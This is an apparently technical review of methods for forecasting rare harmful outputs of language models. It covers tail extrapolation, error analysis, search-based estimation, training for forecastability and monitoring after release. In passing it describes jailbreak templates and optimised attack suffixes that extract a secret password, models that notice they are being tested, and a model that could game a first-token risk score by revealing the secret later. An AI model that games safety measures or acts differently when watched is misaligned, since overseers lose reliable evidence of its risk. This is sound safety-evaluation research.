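Angell and colleagues tested a different kind of forecast on 309 harmful requests, for each of which they had collected 25 paraphrases. They used importance sampling to estimate the risk of all 7,725 paraphrases, then randomly assigned 30% to evaluation and 70% to a simulated deployment. They used the evaluation risks to forecast the chance that the highest risk in the deployment set would exceed various thresholds. In their plots, the forecasts are close to the actual results. They describe the forecasts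 as reliable but give no figure for the error.

Angell and colleagues' test was much easier than the main misuse test of Jones and colleagues. Its deployment set was only about 2.3 times the size of its evaluation set, compared with 10 to 900 times in the Jones test. Angell and colleagues also did not fit a tail. The risks of a random 2,300 paraphrases should closely match those of the other 5,400, except at the very top. There was a 70% chance that the riskiest paraphrase was in the deployment set, in which case the forecast would have ruled out a risk that high.

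The deployment queries were new only in their wording. Angell and colleagues describe a random split of the paraphrases and do not mention keeping those of the same request together. If they split the paraphrases individually, an average request had seven or eight in the evaluation set and 17 or 18 in the deployment set, and the chance that any of the 309 requests was missing from the evaluation set was about 4%. Wording does affect risk, but the test provides no evidence about requests on new subjects, which users would certainly send. A stricter test would put all 25 paraphrases of a request in the same set.

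Angell and colleagues suggest, but did not test, using their risk estimates in the tail forecasts of Jones and colleagues. The forecasts would then use the probability of any harmful reply instead of the probability of one exact sentence, without the computation that ordinary sampling requires.

### Larger deployments, newer models and use by developers

All of these tests are small compared with real use. In Jones and colleagues' longest test without repeated queries, the forecast went from 100 queries to 90,000, just under three powers of ten. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to the 2.5 billion messages that ChatGPT received in a day in 2025 would cover 6.4 powers of ten. That is more than twice as far, although Jones and colleagues expect that forecasts could reach billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. They also found that the overestimates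 grow with distance, which is a reason to expect larger errors at that scale.

Their accuracy figures also come entirely from Claude models from 2024. In 2026, Schwarzer and Niekum tried the same kind of forecast on eleven openly available models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, the largest with 32 billion parameters. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecasts underestimated the worst risk for all eleven models, whereas forecasts in the Claude tests usually overestimated it. They found no trend with model size, but left tests on models as large as the leading commercial ones to future work.

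Anthropic presents the method as a way for developers to act on rare risks before releasing a model. In its account of the work by Jones and colleagues, Anthropic supports this with the experiments described above and does not mention a release decision based on a forecast.

OpenAI has developed a related approach based on counting failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take users' conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. They keep the beginning of each conversation, have the new model write the next reply, and measure how often these replies show misbehaviour. They report that these rates were informative about misbehaviour after release, and more accurate than estimates from conversations selected to be adversarial.

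This approach avoids two weaknesses of artificial test queries. The conversations come from real use, so they should resemble the queries the new model will receive, at least until users change their habits. Models can also often tell when they are being tested, and may then behave differently. Williams and colleagues found that the new model showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in their simulation as in real use, which was not true of traditional evaluations.

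The simulation still has the weakness that Eshra and colleagues point out in direct counts. Even a million regenerated replies without a failure would be consistent with 7,500 failures a day at ChatGPT's 2025 volume. A developer could combine the two approaches by measuring the elicitation probabilities of the same conversations and fitting a tail to the highest. Jones and colleagues make a similar suggestion, to build evaluation sets from past usage.

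## Where the forecast error comes from

Forecasts of the worst query's risk were usually too high in the Claude tests and too low on the toxic prompts that Schwarzer and Niekum tried. A formula that they derived helps to explain how both can happen. Let $q(y)$ be the elicitation score that one query in $e^y$ reaches, $\hat{q}(y)$ the fitted line's forecast of it, and $\psi_{\max}$ the highest score among the $n$ deployment queries. Then

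$$\hat{q}(\log n) - \psi_{\max} = T + C - G + \text{remainder}$$

A positive error means the forecast is too high. The *rank term* $T$ is the error from chance variation in the top scores. The *curvature term* $C$ is the error from a bend in the tail. The *occupancy term* $G$ appears when deployment contains a rare, risky kind of query that the evaluation set happens to lack.

The natural unit for these errors is the slope $q'(\log m)$, where $m$ is the size of the evaluation set. This slope is how much the score rises when queries become $e$ (about 2.7) times rarer. In the running example, one unit is 0.176.

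The formula assumes that all queries are independent draws from one distribution and that $q$ is smooth. It applies to large evaluation sets when the number of scores used in the fit, $k$, is fixed. The remainder becomes negligible only if the relative curvature, $q''/q'$, shrinks to zero further out in the tail, as it does for exponential, normal and lognormal scores. For power laws, and for many scores with a maximum value, the remainder can be as large as the rank term no matter how many queries the developer tests.

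### Chance in the highest scores

Even if the tail is straight, the forecast has an error, because nobody knows how rare the top evaluation queries are. Nine times out of ten, the highest of 1,000 scores belongs to a query with a true rarity between one in 330 and one in 19,500, but the fit assigns it a single value. Jones and colleagues do not say how they chose these values, which statisticians call plotting positions, but Schwarzer and Niekum infer from a graph in the paper that the $i$-th highest of $m$ scores got the standard $i/(m+1)$. The highest of 1,000 scores would then count as one in 1,001.

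That value is the average fraction of queries above the top score. But the line is fitted to logarithms, and the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms. Averaged on a log scale, the highest of 1,000 scores has a rarity of about one in 1,780, while the fit assigns it one in 1,000. The tenth-highest has a rarity of one in 105, close to the one in 100 that the fit assigns. The fit understates the rarity of the top score most, so the line rises too steeply and the forecast is too high.

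The direction of the regression makes the line steeper still. Jones and colleagues regress log survival on the score and then solve for the score. The scores are the noisy quantity, and noise in the explanatory variable flattens a regression's slope. The fitted line therefore shows log survival falling too slowly as the score rises, which becomes a score that rises too quickly with rarity once the equation is solved. A smaller effect works in the opposite direction, because the forecast estimates $Q(n)$, which lies 0.58 units below the average score of the worst query.

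With ten scores, the rank term averages about $0.318 \log(n/m) + 0.061$ units. Schwarzer and Niekum confirmed the predicted values in a million simulated forecasts from exponential scores. The table shows the predicted values applied to the example, with 1,000 evaluation queries and a straight tail. Its last two columns show the average scores converted back to risks.

| Deployment queries | Average error (units) | Worst query's risk | Forecast |
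|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.79 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 100,000 | 1.53 | 0.025 | 0.059 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.26 | 0.085 | 0.19 |

The bias roughly doubles the forecast in this example, but the random part of the rank term matters more. When the deployment set is about 20 times the size of the evaluation set, the mean squared error is 10.4 square units, of which the bias contributes 1.0. The standard deviation is therefore about 3.1 units. In the example, if the worst of 20,000 queries has a risk of 0.007, forecasts one standard deviation either side of the average would be 0.0009 and 0.09, a hundredfold range even though the tail satisfies the method's assumption exactly.

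### Other plotting positions

Hydrologists and statisticians have proposed several alternatives to $i/(m+1)$. Hazen's position is $(i-0.5)/m$. Gringorten derived $(i-0.44)/(m+0.12)$ in 1963 for data that follow a Gumbel distribution, and it comes close to the correct average on the log scale. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the bias for 49 combinations of $k$ and extrapolation ratio, with $k$ from 5 to 50 and ratios from 2 to 1,000. The bias ranged from −0.07 to 3.11 units with the standard positions and from −0.42 to 0.20 with Gringorten's.

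They also derive corrections that remove the rank term's bias exactly. One is to keep the standard positions but read the line at fewer queries than the deployment will have. With ten scores, 1,000 evaluation queries and 100,000 deployment queries, the developer would read it at about 31,000. If the tail is straight, the forecast then matches the average score of the worst query. Another is to reverse the regression by fitting the scores to their average log rarities, which works for any $k$.

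For the twentyfold extrapolation above, these corrections lower the mean squared error only from 10.4 to about 7. No forecast that uses the same ten scores and shifts and scales with them can get below 5.1, and 1.6 of that comes from the randomness of the worst deployment query itself. Schwarzer and Niekum worked out the exact corrections after their experiments and did not test them on a model.

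### Bends in the tail

The curvature term is proportional to $-q''(\log m)$. It is positive for tails lighter than exponential, such as a normal distribution's, and negative for heavier tails, such as a lognormal's upper tail. For ten scores and a tenfold extrapolation, the term is about $-5.9\,q''/q'$ units, so a relative curvature $q''/q'$ of magnitude 0.1 shifts the forecast by more than half a unit. For a hundredfold extrapolation, the coefficient is nearly three times as large.

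Schwarzer and Niekum compared the formula with simulated forecasts for several standard distributions, extrapolating tenfold from 5,000 values. For exponential and lognormal scores, the rank and curvature terms accounted for the average error to within 0.05 units. For a power law, the forecast was 0.7 units lower than these terms accounted for. Uniform scores gave the worst result because the line continued upward past their fixed maximum. The curvature term was +5.9 units and the remainder another +5.7.

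When the tail is heavier than exponential, the rank and curvature terms have opposite signs and can cancel. In the earlier case, where scores grow with the square of $\log n$, the relative curvature is about 0.14 with 1,000 evaluation queries. At 10,000 deployment queries, the two terms almost cancel, and the average forecast is about right. At 100,000 the forecast is too low by roughly 0.9 units, and at a million by roughly 2.5. A developer who checked the method on 10,000 queries would find almost no bias and could wrongly conclude that the tail was straight.

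### Fitting the line to more scores

The gain from using more top scores is easiest to calculate when the tail is straight. For this case, Schwarzer and Niekum quote the unbiased forecast with the smallest possible variance, which adds to the $k$-th highest score a multiple of the average amount by which the higher scores exceed it. For a hundredfold extrapolation, the standard error of this forecast is about 2.5 units with ten scores, 1.3 with 50 and 0.7 with 200. The worst query's score varies by about 1.3 units, so beyond 50 scores most of the remaining error comes from the deployment queries.

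However, using more scores requires the tail to be straight over a wider range. With 1,000 evaluation queries, the top 50 scores extend down to the 95th percentile and the top 200 to the 80th. Schwarzer and Niekum varied $k$ on two scores computed from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. For the length of ChatGPT's reply, the average error followed the formula for a straight tail fairly closely. It fell as $k$ rose, changed sign near $k = 80$, and reached −1.5 units at $k = 500$. The other score was how improbable each word of the reply was, on average, according to the small model Qwen3-0.6B. For this score, the error grew from 1.1 units at $k = 10$ to 6.7 at $k = 500$, which they attribute to curvature in the tail. The best number of scores therefore depends on the tail, so a developer has to try several values to find it.

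### Kinds of query that the test misses

The occupancy term has a different cause. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all queries belongs to a rare, risky kind. The chance that $m$ evaluation queries include none of them while $n$ deployment queries include at least one is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\,\bigl[1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\bigr]$$

When this happens, $G$ is the gap between the highest rare score and the highest common score in deployment, or zero if a common query is the riskiest.

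Schwarzer and Niekum built a game in which this happens often. A system prompt gives a language model a secret password and tells the model never to reveal it, and each query is an attempt to extract the password. A query's risk is the probability that the password is the first token of the reply. Most queries come from four families of jailbreak templates. The other 0.32% end in a string of characters that an automated search chose to make the model reveal the password.

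With 44 evaluation queries, the chance of drawing none of the optimised attacks is $0.9968^{44}$, or about 87%. A deployment of 891 queries includes at least one attack about 94% of the time. If the two sets are independent, the evaluation set has no attacks and the deployment set has at least one about 82% of the time. That chance is slightly higher in the actual experiment, because the researchers split a fixed pool of 935 queries that contained three attacks. Whenever the evaluation set had none, all three were in the deployment set.

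On Qwen3-0.6B, the typical forecast error in the game was about 1.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 57. A version with a stricter system prompt produced larger errors. For one password, the root-mean-square error over 200 random splits was 5.3 orders of magnitude. In one unusually bad split, the worst deployment query had a 38% chance of revealing the password, and the forecast was 10.1 orders of magnitude too low.

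A somewhat larger evaluation set may introduce a different error. About 930 queries would give a 95% chance of including at least one optimised attack, but a single attack among the ten highest scores can distort the line. In the running example, suppose the riskiest of 1,000 queries has a risk of 0.022 instead of 0.0001, while the next nine scores stay on the line. The forecast for 100,000 queries then rises from 0.017 to 0.76. To describe the tail of the optimised attacks themselves, the developer needs well over ten of them. Since they make up only 0.32% of queries, that requires many thousands of queries.

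### Forecasts for real prompts

The password game shows what happens when researchers plant a rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum instead tested eleven models on 85,601 different English prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, none of which were written for the test. The risk score was the probability that a reply begins with a word from a list of offensive words. They did not retrain the models, and they repeated each forecast 200 times with new random draws.

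For every model, the median forecast was too low for at least some deployment sizes. The table shows the ratio of the actual worst risk to the forecast when each forecast used 44 evaluation prompts.

| Qwen3 model | Actual risk ÷ forecast | Gemma 3 model | Actual risk ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8 | 270M | 55 |
| 1.7B | 46 | 1B | 5 |
| 4B | 26 | 4B | 34 |
| 8B | 26 | 12B | 160 |
| 14B | 28 | 27B | 246 |
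| 32B | 19 | | |

Each figure in the table comes from the deployment size at which that model's forecast was furthest below the actual risk, so the typical underestimate was smaller. The figures can't be used to rank the models, because that deployment size may differ between models.

The test was also hard for the method. Ten scores out of 44 are the top 23%, which is hardly the extreme tail, while Jones and colleagues used at least 100 evaluation queries, usually more. The results show that large underestimates can occur without planted attacks, but we can't tell from them whether the tail was bending upward or the small samples lacked a risky kind of prompt.

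The risk score is also narrow, because a reply can open with an offensive word and be harmless, for instance when it quotes the user, or open politely and then give dangerous instructions. The test covers one behaviour on one collection of prompts, so it doesn't measure how well forecasts would work for chemical weapons or misaligned actions.

Schwarzer and Niekum examined larger evaluation sets in a separate analysis of WildChat. They used five scores, including the offensive-word score for Qwen3-0.6B on a slightly wider set of flagged prompts, and extrapolated tenfold each time. The table gives the average error in units of each tail's slope.

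| Score | 1,000 evaluation prompts | 5,000 | 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive first word | −2.5 | +0.4 | +3.4 |
| Rating by a toxicity classifier | +1.1 | +2.5 | +1.0 |
| Length of ChatGPT's reply | +0.6 | +1.9 | +1.0 |
| Improbability of the reply, per token | +1.7 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Improbability of the whole reply | +1.3 | −0.7 | −2.1 |

The offensive-word forecast was too low with 1,000 prompts and too high with 25,000, so the direction of the error depended on the size of the test even for one model and one behaviour. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that the offensive-word score, the toxicity rating and reply length each approach an upper limit in deployment, so they flatten out beyond the evaluation set and the forecast line overshoots. Forecasts for uniformly distributed scores err in the same direction and by a similar amount. But the curvature estimates were unstable, and the errors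 varied too much across sample sizes to confirm this explanation.

### Why forecasts can err in either direction

Jones and colleagues sampled up to 100,000 queries per substance from one model with one instruction. These queries are probably more alike than messages from thousands of users, so a test of several hundred is less likely to miss a whole kind of risky query. With a small occupancy term, the upward bias of the rank term has more influence. With ten scores, that bias rises from about 0.8 units at a tenfold extrapolation to 2.2 at 900-fold, which fits Jones and colleagues' finding that their overestimates grew with the length of the forecast.

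A tail lighter than exponential would also produce overestimates that grow with distance, so the Claude results do not prove that plotting positions caused them. Refitting the same scores with corrected positions would help separate the two explanations. If most of the overestimate disappeared, the rank term would probably be the cause.

The two sets of tests also used different models, behaviours and evaluation sizes. Nobody has run both kinds of query through one model with the same risk measure, so the variety of the queries is a plausible but unproven reason for the difference.

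An earlier version of Schwarzer and Niekum's *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* describes over-prediction as typical and as the direction that favours safety. The later version is rightly more cautious, because the size of the overestimate depends on the number of scores, the extrapolation ratio and the shape of the tail, and a missing kind of query can turn it into a large underestimate. A developer who wants a safety margin should therefore add one deliberately.

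### When deployment queries come from another distribution

So far we have assumed that the evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. If they don't, the error gains another term, the evaluation distribution's score at a rarity of one in $n$ minus the deployment distribution's score at the same rarity. The term is negative when deployment queries are riskier at that level, which makes the forecast too low.

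As in the earlier example of two much riskier queries per million, the Kullback–Leibler divergence can be tiny when this term is large. So can the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. In that example, it would be less than 0.00001.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested a shift in the password game by drawing the evaluation queries only from the mildest family of jailbreaks and the deployment queries from all the others. No evaluation query had more than a 0.7% chance of revealing the password, while the optimised attacks exceeded 50% for 25 of the 40 passwords. The typical error rose from 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

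This shift resembles a missing kind of query, but a larger evaluation set cannot fix it. Adding queries will eventually turn up a rare kind that makes up 0.32% of the evaluation distribution, but not one that is absent from it, whether the developer uses 44 queries or a million. The developer needs at least some queries from the deployment distribution.

### What an uncertainty interval can cover

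A forecast of 0.017 for the worst of 100,000 queries is hard to use without a range. Schwarzer and Niekum mention adding a margin or a confidence bound but do not construct one. A range is simple to construct for a straight tail because the distribution of the rank term is known.

Suppose the tenth-highest of the 1,000 risks in the running example is one in a million, and the nine higher scores exceed the tenth-highest score by 0.176 on average. The table gives the range that would contain the worst of 100,000 queries 90% of the time. The second row assumes that the 50 highest scores lie on the same line.

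| What the developer has | 90% interval for the worst query's risk |
|---|---|
| Ten highest scores | 0.0015 to 0.37 |
| Fifty highest scores | 0.0035 to 0.14 |
| The exact tail | 0.007 to 0.088 |

With ten scores, the upper end of the range is about 250 times the lower end. The last row shows how much of this range would remain with unlimited evaluation data. It comes from the earlier calculation of how much the maximum varies.

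The interval should also allow for a bend. If the shape parameter is 0.1 instead of zero, the forecast of $Q(100{,}000)$ rises from 0.017 to 0.055, and at −0.1 it falls to 0.006. A test of 1,000 queries is too small to distinguish these cases, so the interval should cover all of them and will be wider than the one in the first row of the table. If the developer estimated the risks by sampling replies, they should also repeat the fit with different plausible values for each query's risk and for the judge's error rates.

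The developer could instead base the range on the method's past errors. In the misuse tests by Jones and colleagues, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual worst risk, so a range from a tenth of the forecast to ten times the forecast is a rough 72% interval. The past errors already include the effects of curvature and noise, so the developer doesn't have to model either, but the interval applies only to similar queries, models and extrapolation ratios.

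Neither approach covers a kind of query that is missing from the evaluation data. By the $3/n$ rule, a kind that is absent from 1,000 random queries could still make up 0.3% of deployment, or 300 queries in 100,000. The measured scores don't limit how risky those 300 might be, so without further assumptions, an interval that allowed for them would have to extend to a risk of 1. A developer who reports a narrower interval should state that it assumes no such kind exists and explain why they believe this. They should also state and justify any assumption that the query distribution won't change or that attackers won't adapt to the model's replies.

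## What to do when the tail cannot be trusted

A forecast interval that allows for a missing kind of query extends up to a risk of 1, so it can't help a developer decide whether to release a model. A developer who doubts the tail can search for rare queries instead of extrapolating to them, train the model so that forecasts of its risk become more accurate, or keep updating the forecast with queries users send after release.

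### Searching instead of extrapolating

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared searching with extrapolating on a problem small enough to check by brute force. Wu and Hilton fed random strings of tokens to language models with one, two and four layers. Each model always output its most likely token, so each input either produced a chosen target token or did not. The task was to estimate the fraction of inputs that produce the target, which is a behaviour frequency, not a worst-query risk.

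For each of eight kinds of input, such as English words or hexadecimal strings, they picked up to 256 target tokens with true frequencies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They measured these frequencies by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method had only about 65,000 runs, usually too few for random inputs to produce the target even once.

Two of the methods search using importance sampling over inputs instead of replies, favouring inputs that make the target token more likely. The simpler one treats each input position separately and favours tokens that push the model towards the target. The other takes a random walk, replacing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that work only in combination.

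The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary random inputs. Before a model picks a token, it gives every candidate a numerical score, called a logit. The first method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and calculates how often the gap would close. The second splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and assumes that they are independent. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which produces 4.3 billion artificial states from 65,536 inputs.

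The table converts the average squared errors that Wu and Hilton report on a log scale into typical factors.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, each position separately | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Search, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Extrapolation, recombined states | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Extrapolation, normal distribution | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| The same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |

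The search methods were the most accurate at every model size. The random walk did best on the largest model, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The normal distribution was barely better than a constant guess. Recombining states became more accurate with more samples but levelled off below the searches, so its main problem was the assumption of independence.

All these factors make the methods look somewhat better than they would in practice, because Wu and Hilton first corrected each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true frequencies of other target tokens. A developer would not have true frequencies for equally rare failures. The comparison also doesn't test the Gumbel-tail method, since neither form of extrapolation fits a line to the highest scores. The normal fit is closer to the log-normal baseline that did badly in the Claude tests.

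Search can also fail completely where extrapolation succeeds. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code designed to be impossible to reverse. No feasible search will find an input that produces a chosen hash, but treating the output as random gives an estimated probability of 1 in $2^{256}$. ARC (the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did the research) says it remains more interested in extrapolation. Training a model on failures found by search is ordinary adversarial training, whereas lowering an extrapolated probability would be a new way to make failures rarer. ARC also notes that more advanced search methods exist, so the searches in the table may not be the best available.

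### Climbing towards rare failures

The searches that Wu and Hilton tested need access to a model's internals. Eshra and colleagues need only its replies. Their method, RareTrap, works in rounds:

1. Draw 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and convert them into a prompt of 40 tokens, using a fixed mapping built from a small language model. Do this 1,000 times.
2. Send the prompts to the model under test and measure how severe each reply is, for instance by its length.
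3. Keep the 100 prompts with the most severe replies. Take small random steps from their numbers to generate 900 more prompts, rejecting any step that leads to a reply below the cut-off.
4. Repeat until at least a tenth of the replies reach the target severity.

Each round keeps the top tenth of the previous one, so the probabilities multiply. In a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cut-off rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then to 8,118. In the fourth set, 335 of 1,000 replies reached the target of 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of reaching it is $0.1^3 \times 0.335$, or about 1 in 3,000. The run used 3,700 prompts, which would produce about one such reply with ordinary sampling.

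The estimate for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting was 1.3%. In nearly all of these cases, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance and the model returned no visible text. Across ten openly available models tested on prompts from a single mapping, the figure ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning.

These failures are not very rare. In 16 of the 40 tests on open models, the first 200 prompts were enough, and the lowest probability in the main tests was about 1 in 4,300. Eshra and colleagues compared the method with ordinary sampling in four cases, and in each the method's average over five runs fell inside the 95% interval from ordinary sampling. They claim accuracy only over the range those comparisons cover. Estimating a probability of one in a billion would take about nine rounds, and errors could build up across them.

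The result also depends heavily on the prompts. Building the mapping from a different small model changed one estimate by a factor of nearly 60. The random prompts affected the estimate for Claude in another way, because the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of them.

A method that works towards more severe replies in rounds needs a severity measure that rises gradually. A reply of 1,719 tokens is a step towards one of 20,000, but if the measure only records whether a model reveals a secret, the early rounds can't show which replies came closer to revealing it. Dorman and colleagues likewise warn in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that such methods need a smoothly varying substitute measure when the behaviour is almost always absent.

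Their own method edits replies to a fixed prompt, so it can measure one query's elicitation probability but cannot find rare queries. They tested it on children's stories, estimating how often a model with 8 million parameters writes text that is hard to read. At each step, the method cuts the current story at a random point and has the model rewrite the rest. The rule for accepting a new version favours harder text, and this bias grows stronger over ten stages. At the end, the method reweights all the stories to correct for the bias.

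With about 400 million generated tokens, the method reached probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling did with the same number. The smallest estimates were still rough, and some changed by almost their own size when the researchers doubled the length of the runs. At 400 million tokens per query, an evaluation set of 1,000 queries would take 400 billion tokens. The paper notes that Google reported processing $10^{15}$ tokens a month, a rate at which 400 billion takes about 17 minutes. Long replies from a large model would take far more compute than these 100-token stories.

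Unlike a fitted line, the search also found examples. Many of the hardest texts consisted of one syllable repeated dozens of times, such as "Trurururu". This pattern suggested a filter that uses little compute and counts repeated tokens as the model writes.

### What a search misses and what it produces

Jones and colleagues object that optimising for a behaviour can find cases too rare to ever occur in use, and can also miss the cases that matter. Importance sampling deals with the first problem by giving almost no weight to an input that users would send once in $10^{60}$ messages. But that weight is misleading if attackers run the same search and share what they find.

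Weighting does not help with cases that the search misses. Suppose one kind of failing query makes up one message in a million and another makes up ten in a million. A search that finds only the rarer kind will estimate a frequency of 1 in a million instead of 11, and repeated runs may agree closely because they all miss the more common kind. A tail forecast can also miss a kind of failing query if the evaluation set contains no examples of it. Using several different search methods makes it less likely that they all miss the same queries. Parulekar and Liu, for example, search among a model's internal activations, because text changes only in whole tokens and many rare-event methods need smooth changes.

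To weight a query, the developer must also know how likely users are to send it. Wu and Hilton could calculate this probability exactly because they drew each token independently. For real messages, they suggest using a separate generative model as the input distribution. The estimate would then depend on how well that model represents rare messages, which appear least often in its training data.

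Schwarzer and Niekum chose extrapolation partly because search deliberately causes many failures. The 335 overlong replies from Claude wasted some computing power and did no other harm. If the target were instructions for a nerve agent, a similar run would leave the developer with hundreds of working prompts and their replies. Eshra and colleagues point out that such collections are useful as test cases and training data, but someone could also steal them.

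Developers can reduce this danger by computing the probability of a harmful reply instead of having the model write it, although they still have to protect the prompts. This is harder for software agents, which usually have to act during an evaluation, at least in a simulation. Extrapolation also sometimes involves a deliberate search for failures. Schwarzer and Niekum, for example, used an automated search to create the optimised attacks in their password game.

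### Training a model to be forecastable

If a model's risks on common queries reveal little about its risks on rare ones, a better forecasting formula won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the model itself so that the straight line through its highest evaluation scores predicts its highest deployment scores more accurately.

At every step of training on the password game, the method splits each password's prompts at random into an evaluation set of 44 and a simulated deployment set of 891. It fits a line to the ten highest evaluation scores and extends the line to the 19 highest deployment scores, which are the ones rarer than anything the evaluation set can represent. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

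$$\text{loss} = \sum_{j=1}^{19} w_j \left(\hat{\ell}_j - \ell_j\right)^2$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the log-probability that the model reveals the password on the $j$-th riskiest deployment prompt, and $\hat{\ell}_j$ is its forecast. The weights $w_j$ give each order of magnitude of deployment size equal importance. An added penalty discourages changes in how the model answers ordinary prompts. Because the splits change at every step, the model can't reduce the loss by fitting one particular evaluation set.

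Training can reduce this loss by making the model more dangerous. If a forecast is too low, training can raise it by making the model riskier on the evaluation prompts. If the forecast is too high, training can make the model riskier on the deployment prompts until the actual risk matches it. Schwarzer and Niekum guard against both with a mask that lets each prompt's error influence training only in the direction that would lower that prompt's risk. The mask can't guarantee that no prompt becomes riskier, because all prompts share the same model and an update that lowers one prompt's risk can raise another's.

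A model can become easier to forecast and more dangerous at the same time. In one run without the mask, the squared forecast error on new passwords fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing a password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. Unlike the main method, this run also kept the same split throughout, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from removing the mask.

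### How well the training worked

With the mask, Schwarzer and Niekum trained Qwen3-0.6B on 33 passwords and tested it on seven others. They also trained an agent to cross a grid while avoiding traps. About 0.15% of the grid layouts contained many traps. An evaluation set of 96 layouts usually had no such layouts, while a deployment set of 1,920 had about three. They defined a layout's risk as the agent's expected shortfall from the best possible result.

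The table shows the factor by which the squared forecast error fell. Direct training lowers the risks without regard to the forecast. Calibration corrects the forecast with a formula learned from the training data, without changing the model.

| Method | Password game | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Training for forecastability | about 60 | 14 |
| The same, with calibration | about 75 | 52 |
| Direct training | under 6 | 15 |
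| Direct training, with calibration | under 6 | 26 |
| Calibration alone | under 6 | 6 |

A 60-fold reduction in squared error makes the typical error nearly eight times smaller. In the password game, the typical error falls from a factor of 57 to a factor of 1.7. On the grid, training for forecastability did no better than direct training until the researchers added calibration. However, it raised the agent's average return by 27%, compared with 18% for direct training.

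In the password game, both kinds of training lowered the highest probability of revealing a password by about 40 orders of magnitude. At that level, the forecast's accuracy hardly matters. The forecasts also improved largely because training squeezed the scores together, which makes any forecast error smaller, and not because it straightened the tail. In a harder version of the game, training with the mask cut the squared error 185-fold, but after Schwarzer and Niekum adjusted for the squeezing, the trained model's error was about five times larger than the original's.

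They developed a gentler version for developers who want to change the model as little as possible. It replaces the mask with a rule that lets a prompt's risk rise back to its original value but penalises any further rise, and it limits how far the scores can squeeze together. On the toxic WildChat prompts, where the original forecasts were too low, this version cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 (95% interval 2.3 to 4.4), making the typical error about 1.8 times smaller. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 groups of new prompts. Adjusting for squeezing barely changed the reduction in error, so this gain came from the shape of the tail. The model still answered ordinary prompts normally, whereas the first attempts at training on the toxic prompts, including direct training, had ruined its replies.

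The method needs far more data than a forecast does. To train on groups of 2,300 prompts, the developer has to score all 2,300 repeatedly, including the rare kinds that a small evaluation set would miss. Schwarzer and Niekum expect it to be most useful when a developer needs many forecasts from small sets, since they would all benefit from the same training. They tested new passwords and prompts, but only of the kinds used in training, so the results don't show that the model becomes predictable on an unfamiliar kind of attack. The optimised attacks were also tuned to the original model, while a real attacker would tune new ones to the trained model.

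The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters. The first run at that size reduced the squared error by a factor of only 1.4, because the original error was small and training was too short. In the harder version of the game, the error fell by a factor of at least 131 at all four model sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Nobody has published a test on a model as large as the leading commercial ones.

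### Training against the measure

Once developers train a model to improve a score, the score becomes weaker evidence of safety. In the password game, the score covers only the first token of the reply, so a model could learn to start with something harmless and reveal the password later, which would make the forecast look excellent without making the password any safer.

Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original revealed the password in 388 replies, including 170 where it did so only after the first token. The trained version never revealed it. This is good evidence against the simplest form of evasion, but it cannot confirm a drop of 40 orders of magnitude, because by the $3/n$ rule even 8,064 independent replies would exclude only rates above about 1 in 2,700.

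The trained models also improved under five forecasting methods that training had not used, so they had not just adapted to one formula. But all five methods used the same risk score. A developer should keep some measurements out of training, preferably including some that use different definitions of harm and queries from different sources. If the developer retrains the model whenever it fails one of these checks, the checks gradually become part of the training too.

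### Updating the forecast after release

Jones and colleagues propose continuing to forecast during deployment. The developer would track the highest elicitation probability seen so far, refit the line as more queries arrive, and estimate how much longer the risk will stay acceptable. The forecast would then use real queries instead of artificial ones, and the larger sample would include more of the tail. They describe this as a natural extension of their method but report no experiment on it.

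The developer would need the elicitation probability of each monitored query. Sampling 100 extra replies for each of 100,000 queries a day would take 10 million replies, or 0.4% of ChatGPT's daily messages in 2025. But in the running example, only about two queries in 100,000 have a risk above 0.01, so 100 replies each would be too few. The developer would have to read probabilities from the model or use importance sampling. The monitored queries must also be a random sample of traffic, because the fit depends on knowing how rare each one is.

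A new highest risk is a warning only if it would be very unlikely under the fitted line. If queries are independent and nothing changes, the $n$-th query has a $1/n$ chance of setting a record, so a developer should expect between four and five records between the 1,000th query and the 100,000th. In the example, the fitted line implies that only one query in 2.6 million has a risk above 0.1. The chance of one appearing among the first 10,000 would then be about 0.4%, so a developer who saw one would have good reason to stop trusting the line.

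To estimate how long a deployment can continue, the developer needs a clear rule for when to act. Suppose the model receives 10,000 queries a day and the developer wants to act before any query has a risk above 0.05. The line in the example reaches 0.05 at about 590,000 queries, or 59 days, but there is a 63% chance that such a query arrives by then. To keep that chance to 5%, the developer would have to act after three days, and earlier still to allow for error in the line.

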